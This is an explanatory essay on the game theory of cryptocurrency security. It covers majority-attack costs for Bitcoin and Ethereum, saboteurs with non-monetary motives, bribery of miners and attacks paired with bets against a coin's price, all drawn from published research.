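# Can rational-actor game theory analyse cryptocurrency incentives when participants want more than money?

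## What incentive arguments assume about participants

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose record of payments, the blockchain, is stored on many computers, with no bank or company in charge. Bitcoin, the oldest, is permissionless, meaning anyone may join the network without proving who they are. Because a digital coin is only data, its owner can try to spend it twice, and somebody has to decide which payment came first. A bank would check its own books. Bitcoin instead lets anyone do this job and pays them in new coins, on the theory that people who follow the rules will earn more than people who break them.

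Economists and computer scientists check that theory with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Critics object that the participants in these models want only money and never make mistakes, while real networks have to survive hostile governments, ideologues, thieves and people who do not calculate at all.

### How block producers earn their pay

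Bitcoin runs on proof of work. Computers called miners gather recent payments into batches called blocks, and each block carries a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, which links the blocks in a chain. The network accepts a block only if its own fingerprint begins with a required number of zeros, and the only practical way to find such a fingerprint is trial and error. The miner who succeeds collects newly created coins plus the fees from the payments in the block. Sompolinsky and Zohar explain in *Bitcoin's Underlying Incentives* that the software makes a valid fingerprint harder to find whenever blocks arrive faster than about one every ten minutes. Extra computing power therefore changes who gets the new coins but not how many are created, and a miner with a tenth of the power should find about a tenth of the blocks.

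Sometimes two miners finish blocks at nearly the same moment and the chain forks. Miners then follow whichever branch contains the most work (usually the longest). Blocks on the losing branch earn nothing, and this lost income is the only penalty. eth2book's *Technical Overview*, part of Benjamin Edgington's online book about the cryptocurrency Ethereum, notes that proof of work has no explicit punishments inside the protocol.

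Ethereum now uses proof of stake, which includes penalties. Its block producers, called validators, lock up coins (ether, or ETH) as a deposit. The software picks validators at random to propose blocks, and the others vote on those blocks. According to Ethereum's documentation, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, validators earn ether for timely and correct votes, but a validator who misses the most important votes loses as much as those votes would have paid. A validator who signs two different blocks for the same slot, or casts two conflicting votes, faces a far worse penalty called slashing, in which the network destroys part of the deposit and expels the validator.

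How much a slashed validator loses depends on how much other stake is slashed around the same time. A validator with 32 ETH loses only 0.0078125 ETH immediately, but a second penalty follows 18 days later. eth2book's *Slashing* gives this penalty as the smaller of *B* and 3*SB*/*T*, where *B* is the validator's balance, *S* is the total stake slashed in the surrounding 36 days and *T* is all the stake in the network. Each slashed validator therefore loses about 30 percent of its balance if a tenth of all stake is slashed, and all of it if a third is. The formula is set to take the full balance at one third because Ethereum treats a block as final once two thirds of the stake has voted for it, so two conflicting blocks can both become final only if at least a third of the stake voted for both.

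### Nakamoto's greedy attacker

In a majority attack, someone uses more than half of a network's mining power to rewrite recent history or exclude transactions. In the simplest version, the attacker pays a shop for goods and waits for delivery while secretly building a branch of the chain in which the same coins go back to the attacker. Once the secret branch is longer than the public one, the attacker publishes it, everyone's software switches to it, and the payment to the shop disappears.

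In *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that introduced the system, Satoshi Nakamoto calculated an attacker's odds of catching up with honest miners. Let *p* be the chance that honest miners find the next block and *q* the chance that the attacker does. If *q* is smaller than *p*, an attacker who is *z* blocks behind has probability (*q*/*p*)^*z* of ever catching up. A shop that wants the risk below 0.1 percent must wait for 5 blocks against an attacker with 10 percent of the computing power, 24 blocks against 30 percent and 340 against 45 percent. If *q* is at least as large as *p*, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually, however long the shop waits.

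That calculation doesn't depend on motive. An attacker with a tenth of the computing power will almost certainly fail, whether the aim is theft or revolution. Motives do affect whether enough people mine honestly to prevent hostile miners from gaining a majority, and what someone with a majority chooses to do with it.

In one short paragraph, Nakamoto argues that a "greedy attacker" with more computing power than all the honest miners together could use it to take back payments or to mine new coins, and "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules". The attacker can reverse only their own payments, because other computers reject any block that creates money from nothing or spends someone else's coins. Honest mining would earn the attacker more new coins than everyone else combined. Theft would also undermine the system in which the attacker's own wealth is held.

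When Nakamoto was discussing the design on the Cryptography mailing list, a reader objected that criminals already controlled networks of 100,000 hijacked machines. Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, answered that reversing one's own payments was "like bouncing a check" and would bring in less than mining. Owners of hijacked networks too small to attack could still make money by mining, which would increase the computing power anyone else needed for an attack. Nakamoto called these criminals the "honest nodes" and admitted to needing a better word. The argument therefore assumes that participants want bitcoins, whether or not they are decent people.

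The incentive argument grew stronger when Bitcoin miners began using chips that do nothing but mine. Sompolinsky and Zohar observe that an owner of millions of dollars' worth of these chips has a long stream of future bitcoin income to protect. They also note that the argument is weaker for someone who rents mining equipment for an afternoon, because that person has no such stake.

Nakamoto's conclusion follows if the attacker wants money, gains and loses only through the attacked coin, and correctly compares attacking with following the rules. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

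### The same argument as a table

In this example, two large mining companies, A and B, could each rent enough extra mining power to attack. The numbers below are invented profits in millions of dollars, with A's first and B's second. An attack by one company frightens investors and leaves both companies poorer, and if both attack, the coin becomes worthless.

| | B follows the rules | B attacks |
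|---|---|---|
| **A follows the rules** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A attacks** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B follows the rules, A makes 3 by following them too and 1 by attacking. The same holds for B if A follows the rules. The top left cell is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Because both players follow the rules in that cell, the system in the table is also incentive compatible, meaning each participant does best by following the rules if the others do.

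So far the numbers have represented money, but game theory does not require that. Till Grüne-Yanoff explains in *Game Theory* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that an outcome may be a cash prize, but may also be winning or feeling guilty, and that the theory deals only with how players evaluate outcomes. A utility function records these evaluations by giving higher numbers to outcomes the player wants more.

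Now suppose a government owns A, wants the coin gone, and values a successful attack on an otherwise working network as much as 4 million dollars. Only the bottom left cell changes, to 5, 1. If B follows the rules, A gets 3 by following them and 5 by attacking, so A attacks. When A attacks, B still prefers 1 to 0, so it keeps following the rules. The equilibrium moves to the bottom left cell, and the system is no longer incentive compatible, even though A has made no error. If the political benefit is *v*, A attacks whenever 1 + *v* is greater than 3.

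Formal work on blockchains usually states what payoffs it assumes. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) counts a protocol as secure when rational players, alone or in coalitions, have no incentive to deviate from it. *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting* (2025) is more explicit. It proves that no coalition below a certain size can raise its earnings by more than a small percentage if miners "only care about how much money they receive". It also fixes the total of rewards and fees in advance, so an attack can change how that total is divided but cannot reduce it. The model therefore excludes Nakamoto's point that attackers would undermine their own wealth.

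Even for players who care only about money, following the rules is not always the most profitable choice. A miner with a large enough share can gain by selfish mining, withholding new blocks and releasing them strategically. Earlier theoretical work by Kiayias and colleagues, in a simplified model, placed the share at which honest mining stops being the best choice somewhere between 0.308 and 0.455. The algorithms in *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining* (2026) bring the upper and lower limits to within 0.00000025 of each other at each of a million parameter settings. This precise result applies to miners with the motive the researchers assumed.

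### Unusual goals, outside gains and mistakes

The government in the example values something besides money, but the ordinary method still works once the payoff table includes what it values.

The same numbers also fit a different story, in which A is a private company that cares only about profit and has placed a bet that will pay 4 million dollars if the coin's price collapses. The bottom left cell again becomes 5, 1, and A again attacks. This A is exactly the player Nakamoto had in mind, and the mistake was to leave the market for such bets out of the table. In both stories the 4 million is an outside payoff, meaning any gain from an attack that is not paid in the attacked system's coins. The arithmetic is the same, but the two stories call for different evidence. Judging whether a network has to fear ideologues requires finding out what particular people want and how much they would give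 for it, whereas a profitable bet against the coin is open to anyone who wants money and has some capital.

Mistakes pose a different problem, because correcting the payoffs cannot fix the prediction. Suppose the table keeps its original payoffs, 3 for following the rules and 1 for attacking, but A attacks anyway because someone misread the market or misconfigured a server. The prediction fails because A is not choosing the highest payoff. The same is true of bounded rationality, which is decision-making limited by information, attention, computing ability or habit.

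Slashing on Ethereum is a real example. As far as Edgington could determine in eth2book, nearly every slashing to date happened because an operator ran the same validator keys on two machines at once, perhaps to stay online if one failed, and the machines contradicted each other. The one exception Edgington knew of was a deliberate attack on a relay (a service that passes ready-made blocks to validators). The operators in the ordinary cases wanted money, and their gains came from within the protocol, but they made mistakes. Edgington concludes that the immediate penalty has so far only punished small operators for bad setups, and argues for abolishing it. Slashing may still deter deliberate attackers, since attacks it prevented would not appear in the record.

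Writers on cryptocurrency often call all of this "irrational". An undated opinion piece on CryptoCoinsNews, for example, groups together the Islamic State, lazy people, a "crypto-kamikaze pilot" who destroys a personal fortune along with the network, and the tendency to rely on whatever comes most easily to mind. It asks what economic model could explain the pilot. The ordinary model can, if it is given a different utility function. Laziness is a taste for leisure if the lazy person has weighed up the loss, and bounded rationality if not. Only the reliance on what comes easily to mind is plainly a failure to optimise.

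The attackers usually cited as exceptions to profit-seeking differ in the same way. A political group that wants to destroy a currency has an unusual goal. A state may have one too, or it may attack for an ordinary advantage that the model omits, such as protecting its own currency. States can also change other people's payoffs. In *Incentive Politics* (2023), a thread on the Cryptography mailing list, Christian Huitema imagined the United States government fining miners who put ransomware payments into the chain. Criminals may not be exceptions, since a thief who wants bitcoins and calculates carefully is the pure profit-seeker Nakamoto's argument was about. Some computer scientists avoid sorting motives by allowing for Byzantine participants, whose behaviour they make no assumptions about. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to the Study of Blockchain's Robustness* (2024) includes these alongside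 honest and rational participants.

### A million dollars to end Bitcoin

Huitema's remark was part of an argument that ran for about a week in October 2023, on the same list where Nakamoto had answered the question about hijacked machines. Phillip Hallam-Baker started it by predicting that cryptocurrency would end with "mining consortiums trying to stave off bankruptcy by unwinding the chain", meaning rewriting its history. His prediction is about miners who seek profit. A failing mining company has little future income to protect, so it has the least reason to preserve the coin's long-term value.

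Ray Dillinger doubted that attackers could profit, for the same reason as Nakamoto but in stronger terms. He argued that a visible attack more than six blocks deep would send the price of bitcoin to zero within a minute. Exchanges would close, overwhelmed by sell orders, and the thieves would be left with worthless coins. In his view, people value bitcoin because they believe that miners' financial motives favour security, and the certainty of ruin if that belief failed helps to keep those motives aligned with security. He saw no upside for attackers "unless they want to kill the system completely".

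Hallam-Baker accepted the forecast of a crash and addressed the exception. "If I could wipe out $BTC for a million bucks", Hallam-Baker wrote, "I would do that in a heartbeat", because ending the carbon emissions from mining would be worth the money. Hallam-Baker was sure that others with more money felt the same. On this view, arguments from self-interest fail because the people making them show "insufficient imagination" about others' interests. Hallam-Baker also suggested that someone might rewrite the chain to hide a huge fraud, which would be an ordinary, greedy form of outside gain.

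Dillinger and Hallam-Baker thus agreed about the consequences of an attack but disagreed about who might welcome them. Hallam-Baker described a sabotage attack, which is meant to destroy a currency's value or use. Dillinger's reasoning works in reverse for a saboteur, who prefers a more complete collapse. The offer is not irrational, since it has a definite goal and a price.

Sebastian Stache raised another deterrent that is missing from the protocol, arguing that wiping out Bitcoin would be illegal and that the person who did it would probably end up in prison. Hallam-Baker, who owned no bitcoin, questioned whether rewriting the chain was a crime at all when the system's own rule is that the longest chain wins, and called it "an admission of failure" to depend on the police. This objection is a strong criticism of Bitcoin's promise to do without trusted authorities, but it doesn't help predict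 what people will do, because a would-be attacker who fears prison will take that risk into account whether or not the designers did.

### When any motive will do

Hallam-Baker's appeal to imagination also has a problem, because no behaviour can count against the theory if analysts may add any motive to the utility function. If someone destroys a currency at a loss, an analyst can say that they valued its destruction, and if nobody does, the analyst can say that nobody valued it enough.

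Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, separates two claims that defenders of rational choice tend to confuse. The first is that people maximise visible rewards, usually money, which Hodgson judges that experiments have refuted. The second is that people maximise utility, which no experiment can refute because nobody can observe utility. Suppose that someone prefers a certain $10 to a 2 percent chance of $1,000, which is worth $20 on average. This choice does not maximise expected money, but it is consistent with maximising utility if we assume that the person dislikes risk. Hodgson objects that the utility theory explains too little, since every definite prediction comes from extra assumptions about what people want, but does not think this makes the theory false or meaningless.

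One response is to infer preferences from choices and make no claims about psychology. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that theorists can then predict only that people do what they do, according to Grüne-Yanoff's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is a practical problem for a cryptocurrency, because evidence that someone wanted to attack it comes too late to be useful if the only evidence is the attack itself.

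Some motives may also not fit in a payoff table. Grüne-Yanoff describes an argument by Francesco Guala about reciprocity, or answering kindness with kindness. Whether an act was kind depends on what else the other person could have done, so its value depends on how the game was played as well as on the outcome. Guala argues that standard utility theory cannot represent this. If he is right, the theory does exclude some motives, and people who reciprocate refute it. Retaliation seems to have the same structure, so the argument may also apply to claims that revenge is just one more entry in a utility function.

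For most motives, the remedy is to state the motive and estimate its size before looking at the behaviour. In the table, A attacks only if *v* is more than 2, which is a testable prediction if *v* is estimated from something other than the attack itself. Hallam-Baker's million dollars is a crude estimate of this kind. It implies an attack if one costs less than that, but implies nothing about what someone would do if an attack cost a billion. Defenders of Bitcoin need to give a similar estimate, because a long run without a successful majority attack is equally consistent with everyone able to mount one wanting only money and with there being many saboteurs who cannot yet afford one.

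## Cost-of-attack models and attackers who want to do damage

Since 2013, economists and computer scientists have tried to work out what an attack on Bitcoin would cost and how much the answer depends on what the attacker wants.

### The Goldfinger attack

In *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013) asked why miners would obey the rule to extend the longest branch of the chain when nothing forces them to. Their answer is that if all the other miners follow the rule, a lone miner gains nothing by building elsewhere. Blocks are no easier to find on another branch, and the miner risks ending up on one that everyone else ignores.

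The same proof works for infinitely many other rules. A rule only has to specify where miners should build and, once someone adds a block there, that they should build on the new block. Honest mining is therefore one Nash equilibrium among many. Kroll and colleagues suggest that miners settled on it because the original software used it. Miners have also overridden it. When a software bug split the network in two in March 2013, they agreed to abandon the longer branch, although this meant giving up the rewards they had earned there.

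The proof assumes that no group holds more than half of the mining power. Kroll and colleagues doubted that a group with a majority could steal enough to cover its costs, because sellers who feared reversed payments would stop accepting bitcoins. They saw more danger in an attack by someone who gains from the currency's collapse. They called this a Goldfinger attack, after the villain of the 1964 film, who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold rises in value. The paper lists three possible attackers: a government enforcing its laws, a protest movement, and an investor who has bet on a fall in the price. In 2013, protesters seemed to have too little money and the available bets seemed too small, so governments were the most plausible threat.

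Kroll and colleagues model the attack as a game between Auric, who wants to destroy the currency, and Bond, who stands for everyone who owns it. Bond first decides how much to pay the miners, and Auric then decides whether to outspend them. Suppose the currency is worth $100 million to Bond and its destruction is worth $60 million to Auric. Bond has to pay the miners $60 million to deter Auric. If its destruction is worth $120 million to Auric, defending the currency would cost Bond more than it is worth, so Bond lets Auric destroy it.

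Bond does worse without knowing how much Auric values destroying the currency. If that value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $200 million, Bond's best choice is to pay $50 million, which saves the currency only one time in four. Auric may not even have to attack, because a believable threat could scare owners into selling. The lower price would drive miners away, which would make a real attack cheaper.

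The game leaves out how long an attack lasts and what happens to the attacker's machines, and both matter a great deal.

### Budish's three equations

The economist Eric Budish supplied those details. He reduced the problem to three short equations in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018), and the Quarterly Journal of Economics published a much longer version as *Trust at Scale* (2025). The derivation and numbers below follow the July 2024 draft of *Trust at Scale*.

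Let *P* be the reward for one block, *N* the amount of honest mining power, and *c* the cost of running one unit of that power for the ten minutes a block takes. If the total cost *Nc* is less than *P*, mining is profitable and more people join. If it is greater, some leave. Entry and exit stop when

*Nc* = *P*.

This is the zero-profit condition. Now suppose an outsider brings in *a* times as much power as all the honest miners together, where *a* is greater than 1, and needs it for the time of *t* blocks. The attack costs *atNc*. If a successful attack brings in *V*, then the system is incentive compatible only if

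*atNc* > *V*.

Because *Nc* equals *P*, the second condition becomes

*P* > *V*/*at*.

The network has to pay *P* every ten minutes for as long as it exists, while the attacker collects *V* once. Budish compares this to a bank that cannot rely on police or courts, and so must always have enough guards at the door to outnumber any gang that might turn up.

Budish assumes that sellers wait an hour before delivering goods and that the attacker spreads the fraudulent payments over another hour. The cheapest attack then uses 1.43 times the honest miners' computing power for about 14 blocks, so *at* is about 20. Each block reward must therefore be at least 5 percent of what an attacker could steal, which means the required spending grows in proportion to the possible theft. Protecting the network against a $1 billion theft would require $50 million every ten minutes, or about $2.6 trillion a year.

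Even this may overstate the system's security, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks on the secret branch. Budish proves that these rewards cover the entire cost of the attack if the attacker mines as efficiently as everyone else, the coin keeps its price, and the software does not make blocks harder to find during the attack. Budish calls this frictionless case unrealistic but treats it as a useful benchmark.

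### Why specialised machines help

So far the attacker has paid only for the use of mining equipment, as if they could rent it or resell it at no loss. But Bitcoin's specialised mining chips have no other use, and ordinary computers can't replace them. Budish estimates that all the computers in Amazon's cloud business would provide about 0.05 percent of Bitcoin's mining power. An attacker who buys the chips and causes Bitcoin's price to collapse is therefore left with nearly worthless equipment.

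If *C* is the price of enough hardware to supply one unit of power, the attacker loses about *NC*, and security requires only that *NC* exceed *V*. This loss is far more than the running cost because miners spread the price of a machine over many thousands of blocks, so a modest reward per block supports a large stock of equipment. Budish assumes that equipment makes up 40 percent of mining costs and that interest and depreciation come to 50 percent of its value a year. A block reward of $250,000 then supports $12.5 billion of hardware, equal to 50,000 block rewards. Without this loss, the attack cost 20 block rewards, so the same payments to miners now protect against a prize 2,500 times as large.

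This works even if the coin keeps some of its value. Electricity costs the same after a crash, so a fall in mining income first reduces the value of the machines. If hardware makes up 40 percent of mining costs, Budish's figure, a lasting 20 percent fall in the coin's price halves the hardware's value, and a lasting 40 percent fall reduces it to zero.

Budish thinks the threat of collapse may explain why nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin, but he considers it a poor foundation for a financial system. A collapse would also ruin every honest owner, and an attacker who wants to do damage could try to cause one. Smaller coins often lack even this deterrent. Bitcoin Gold, an offshoot of Bitcoin that people could mine with ordinary graphics cards, lost about $18 million to a majority attack in May 2018.

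### A thief, a protester and a state

Budish's *V* can stand for any gain, but separating the attacker's motives makes it easier to see what a crash does. Let *V* now be what the attacker takes in the attacked coin and *B* the outside payoff, whether political or financial. Deterrence then requires

cost > *V* + *B*.

Schwab Asset Management's *Valuing Crypto Through the Lens of a 51% Attack* gives recent figures for Bitcoin, using data from mid-2026. A miner who finds a block receives 3.125 new bitcoins. At Schwab's illustrative price of $75,000 each, plus a small allowance for fees, that comes to about $250,000. If attackers could rent the machines, an attack would cost $5 million, based on Budish's figure of 20 block rewards.

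Schwab Asset Management estimates that an attacker could buy machines equal to 51 percent of the network's present computing power for $5.2 billion, which is 1.78 million machines at $2,950 each. But Schwab's tables show that an outsider who added these machines to the ones already running would have only 34 percent of the enlarged network. To control a majority, the outsider would need about 3.5 million machines, which would cost $10.3 billion at the same price.

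The table applies that figure to three attackers. The thief's $300 million is the top of Schwab's range for what a double-spending attack might take. The state's $40 billion is invented and equals about 3 percent of the value of all bitcoins.

| Attacker | Gain if the price holds | Gain if the coin collapses | Hardware lost in a collapse | Net result of a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | $300 million | 0 | $10.3 billion | −$10.3 billion |
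| Hallam-Baker | 0 | $1 million | $10.3 billion | about −$10.3 billion |
| State | 0 | $40 billion | $10.3 billion | +$29.7 billion |

If the price collapsed, the thief's recovered coins would be worthless, as Dillinger argued. A much smaller fall would also deter the theft. Under Budish's assumptions about equipment, a lasting price drop of little more than 1 percent would reduce the value of the thief's machines by about $300 million. But if the price held and the machines kept their value, the theft would be profitable. Nakamoto's argument about the greedy attacker therefore depends heavily on how the market reacts.

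The other two attackers fail if the price holds. A crash gives them *B*, so it counts as a gain, and its only remaining cost to them is that their mining machines become scrap. That loss is more than enough to stop Hallam-Baker, who would need about 10,000 equally generous allies to cover it. In June 2013, five such people could have paid, since Bitslog's *The Bitcoin Eternal Choice for the Dark Side Attack (ECDSA)* (2013) put the price of enough mining hardware at about $5 million. Most of Bitcoin's protection against people like Hallam-Baker has come from the growth of mining since then.

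The state attacks because it values Bitcoin's collapse at $40 billion and the attack costs $10.3 billion. The same comparison applies whatever the state's motive, so a state that valued the collapse at $5 billion would not attack.

An attacker's aim also affects whether the threat of retaliation deters them. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, discusses a model by Moroz and colleagues in which the victim of a theft can launch a counterattack and restore the original payment. The prospect of this expensive fight can deter a thief. Newman points out that it does not deter someone who profits from the currency's fall, because a second attack on the chain does not restore public confidence.

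### Wanting to attack and being able to pay

The inequality tests deterrence, or whether an attack is worth its cost to a particular attacker. To buy an attack, the attacker must also be able to pay for it. Hallam-Baker might value the end of Bitcoin at far more than a million dollars and still not have the money, while a rich government might have the money but no interest in spending it.

Deterrence depends on the attacker's expected net cost, after selling whatever still has value and collecting any block rewards, while affordability depends on how much the attacker must raise at the start. In Budish's frictionless case the net cost is zero, so it deters nobody who has anything to gain, but the attacker must still obtain more mining power than all other miners combined.

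Defenders of Bitcoin can answer the objection about strange motives by arguing that if an attack costs more than anyone can raise, it makes no difference whether the attacker is greedy, political or mad. This reply is stronger than Nakamoto's because it requires no assumption about utility functions. But it holds only if the cost really is out of reach, and published estimates of that cost differ.

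Dubach's *Bitcoin Security* reports that Farokhnia and Goharshady calculated in 2024 that the hardware for a majority of Bitcoin's computing power would cost $6.77 billion. They also found that an attacker with only 30 percent of the power, costing about $2.9 billion, would have a better than 95 percent chance of success within 34 days. Campbell Harvey of Duke University put the cost of an attack at about $6 billion in 2025, according to Bitcoin Sistemi's *Finance Professor Issues Warning About Bitcoin (BTC)*. His estimate included $4.6 billion for hardware, $1.34 billion for data centres and $130 million for a week's electricity. Justin Drake, a developer of the rival currency Ethereum, put the cost at about $10 billion in an interview reported by ForkLog. *BFT Attacks on Bitcoin and Ethereum No Longer Economically Feasible* (2024) reports that researchers at the data company Coin Metrics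 estimated the cost of producing enough machines at $20 billion.

Most of these sums are small for a large government. Physical limits are harder to overcome with money. Schwab Asset Management estimates that substations, cooling, buildings and other infrastructure for the 1.78 million machines in its scenario would cost about $10 billion. The machines would draw 6,470 megawatts. Doubling the number of machines to get a true majority would roughly double the infrastructure cost and the power draw, and bring the total cost to about $29 billion. The state in the table would still attack at that price, and it might recover some of the money because power connections and buildings have other uses.

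Factories make perhaps 2.5 million mining machines in a good year. An attacker who bought half of them would need nearly three years to collect 3.5 million, while honest miners bought the other half. As long as the old machines stayed in use, the attacker would never catch up. Schwab similarly projects that after two years of network growth, the machines that equal 51 percent of today's power would provide 22 percent of the total. These obstacles apply to an attacker who buys on the open market. A government able to make its own chips or take over existing machines would not have to wait for the same supply.

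Schwab concludes that an attack would be a terrible investment, with a payback period of about 23 years. That gives a thief good reason to stay away, but it doesn't matter to a saboteur. *A model for Bitcoin's security* has the same limitation. It observes that before they start, miners in effect buy half of the coins they expect to mine over the next two years. It infers that harming the coin would be irrational for them, which follows only if they want those coins.

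### What it costs to attack Ethereum

Someone attacking Ethereum has to buy ether instead of machines. According to The Block's *Attacks on Bitcoin and Ethereum now 'economically unfeasible'* (2024), Coin Metrics estimated that acquiring 34 percent of the stake would have cost $34.39 billion at the end of 2023, when one ether cost $2,279. The purchase would also have taken months.

Slashing is meant to make the attacker lose this capital without a crash. Bitcoin can't do the same because its software has no control over miners' hardware. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, by Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, distinguishes "scorched earth", where an attack ruins everyone, from targeted punishment, where only the attacker loses capital. It proves that targeted punishment is possible if the attacker holds less than two thirds of the stake and messages cross the network within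 a known time. An attacker with more than two thirds can withdraw its stake before the network confirms the penalty.

A saboteur may be able to do damage by halting Ethereum, without rewriting any of its history. Finality takes the votes of two thirds of the stake, so validators with more than a third can prevent it by not voting. Because this looks the same as a broken internet connection, the network penalises it slowly. Budish calculates that halting Ethereum for a day would cost the attacker 0.09 percent of the honest stake, a week 4.68 percent and two weeks 20.53 percent.

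The honest stake implied by the Coin Metrics estimate was worth about $67 billion. A one-day halt would therefore have cost about $60 million and a week-long halt about $3 billion, if the price of ether held up. The attacker would first have needed some $34 billion of ether. Ethereum's protection against a short shutdown thus comes almost entirely from the expense of acquiring that stake, since the penalty is small for anyone who already controls it.

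### Bribing the miners

All these estimates assume that the attacker buys a majority of the mining power. Hallam-Baker suggested a cheaper way: hacking the computers that coordinate mining pools, groups of miners who combine their power and share the rewards. Four pools accounted for about 70 percent of Bitcoin's mining power in June 2026, according to Schwab Asset Management. The pools do not own most of the machines, and Schwab expects miners to leave a pool that misbehaves. But they may not notice and leave in time, since an attack that replaces a few hours of blocks may be over in a day.

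An attacker could also pay the miners to join in. Budish's reasoning suggests this would be expensive, because miners who help destroy the coin lose their own future income, and the attacker would have to make up for all of it. But Newman shows that small miners would accept much less.

A miner might stand to lose $100 million of future income if the attack succeeds. They would lose it whether or not they took part, so their decision depends on how much joining changes the odds. If joining raises the chance of success by one in a thousand, it costs the miner an expected $100,000, plus the block rewards given up during the attack. A slightly larger bribe makes joining the better choice. With 60 such miners, the attacker pays about $6 million for lost future income instead of $6 billion. A miner who is sure that the attack will succeed anyway needs almost no bribe.

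If a successful attack would cost a miner *L*, and the miner's participation raises the probability of success by *e*, the bribe has to cover only *eL*. The smaller the miner, the smaller *e* is. So when Bitcoin has many small, independent miners, none of them has much reason to refuse a bribe, even though having many independent miners is supposed to protect Bitcoin.

Newman then lets miners change sides after every block and designs payments that make joining the attack their best choice at each step. In the Bitcoin example, the attacker rewrites about a day of transaction history with the help of miners who together hold 60 percent of the mining power, each with no more than 5 percent. The expected cost was about 12,200 bitcoins, or $310 million in 2023. On the same assumptions, fully compensating miners for their lost future earnings would have cost about a million bitcoins, or roughly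 $25 billion.

The expected cost is low because the attack almost always succeeds quickly. The attacker has to offer larger bribes when the outcome is in doubt, since each miner's choice then matters more, and in the worst case the attacker in Newman's model would owe about $60 billion. Miners have to believe that the attacker could and would pay this. They would also want to be paid in another currency, because the attack might make bitcoins worthless. Newman suggests that an attacker might insure against the worst case, but it is hard to see who would sell that insurance. Bribery therefore makes deterrence much weaker, but most people still could not afford an attack.

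The scheme works poorly against Ethereum because validators who take part lose their own stake to slashing, however little their participation affected the result. The attacker therefore has to pay each one enough to cover that loss.

The miners in Newman's result can all be profit-seekers, as in the standard model, with no saboteur among them. The attack depends on most of them seeking profit, and it would fail if miners with more than half of the mining power refused bribes on principle. Newman doubts that they would refuse, because few miners left the mining pool F2Pool when it manipulated the timestamps on its blocks to earn a little more.

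## The argument that outside profits defeat any rationality assumption

In 2013, Kroll and colleagues thought the available bets against Bitcoin were too small to make an investor likely to attack it. In *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, Ford and Böhme (2019) used such bets to argue more generally that no open system can safely assume its participants are rational, because relying on that assumption gives some rational person a reason to violate it.

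### Three premises and an attacker called P

The argument has three premises:

1. The system is open. Anyone can join under a pseudonym, perhaps for a modest fee, so nobody can count on the police to find an attacker.
2. The system is not economically dominant. People outside it can raise, at least for a while, about as much money as the whole system is worth.
3. The system's security depends on some behaviour not occurring. Participants could do something that would visibly break the system, or make it likelier to break, and the designers assume they won't because it would lose them money.

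If the third premise is false, the system already withstands arbitrary behaviour and has no need of a rationality assumption.

Ford and Böhme then imagine a newcomer, P, who joins, follows the rules for a while, and buys whatever coins or machines an attack requires. In a separate market, P gradually builds a bet that the coin's price will fall. Then P does what the designers ruled out. P loses money inside the system, as they predicted, but the price drops and the bet pays more than P lost. The attack doesn't have to succeed every time. P only needs to know that the system is more likely to fail than other people think, which P knows because P is the one attacking it.

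P has maximised profit across both markets, but looks like a Byzantine participant to anyone who sees only the attacked system, where P has paid to do damage. Ford and Böhme conclude that an open system is secure only if it would survive its "rational" participants behaving arbitrarily, so the rationality assumption "offers no actual benefit". Their argument would apply even if every participant, like P, wanted only money and made no mistakes.

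### How large the bet has to be

The simplest bet against a coin is a short sale. Oettler's *Short Selling* gives the example of someone who sells a borrowed asset for €100, buys it back for €90 and keeps the €10 difference. Futures and options can give similar exposure without any borrowing.

Let *N* be the value of the coins sold short, *d* the fraction by which the price falls, and *C* the net cost of the attack. The profit is *Nd* − *C*, so the attacker breaks even when

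*N* = *C*/*d*.

Suppose an attack costs $50 million and cuts the price by 25 percent. The attacker breaks even with a short of $200 million. A short of $300 million would bring in $75 million and leave a profit of $25 million. If the price fell by only 10 percent, the same short would bring in $30 million and the attacker would lose $20 million.

Real attackers may fail, and they may not collect everything they win. If the attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attacker collects a share *k* of the paper gain, the break-even short rises to *C*/(*pkd*). With an 80 percent chance of success and half the gain collected, the attacker in the example needs a short of $500 million. However, the economists Gans and Halaburda show that a majority attack can have a negative cost, in which case the attacker profits even without a short, and a short adds to the profit.

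### Does a profitable attack have to exist?

Ford and Böhme write that their reasoning "effectively guarantees the existence of attacks" against every open system that assumes rationality, but their three premises do not establish this. Suppose a coin is worth $100 million in total, the cheapest attack costs $80 million, and other people will accept no more than $60 million of bets against the coin. Anyone can join, many outsiders have $100 million, and the attack would work, so all three premises hold. Even if the price fell to zero, the attacker would lose $20 million overall.

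The argument has a gap between its second premise and the bet. The premise establishes that P can afford a large position, but P also needs somebody to take the other side. Ford and Böhme say P will eventually find takers as long as some people trust the system and will bet on it. But those people may not bet enough to give P the size of short it needs to break even.

The argument proves that a designer cannot rule out a profitable attack by getting the protocol's rewards and penalties right, because the protocol has no control over bets that people make elsewhere. This is a serious objection to any security proof that counts only payments inside the system, but it does not make every rationality assumption useless. For example, suppose we assume that nobody can gain more than $50 million by breaking a coin. If that is true, a rational attacker will not mount an attack that costs $80 million.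 The assumption may be false, but people can check it against the size of the markets. Ford and Böhme call their argument a "rough and informal sketch" and suggest that someone formalise it.

### Who takes the other side

Many people who buy Bitcoin futures or options expect the price to rise and have no view about majority attacks, and their numbers have grown. Options on BlackRock's Bitcoin fund began trading in November 2024, and by 9 October 2025 the open contracts were worth $53.3 billion, according to Kaiko's *Measuring Risk in Crypto Options*. Ford and Böhme predicted this in 2019. They argued that markets for betting on a coin mature as the coin becomes important, so a system that relies on rationality is safe only until it becomes worth attacking.

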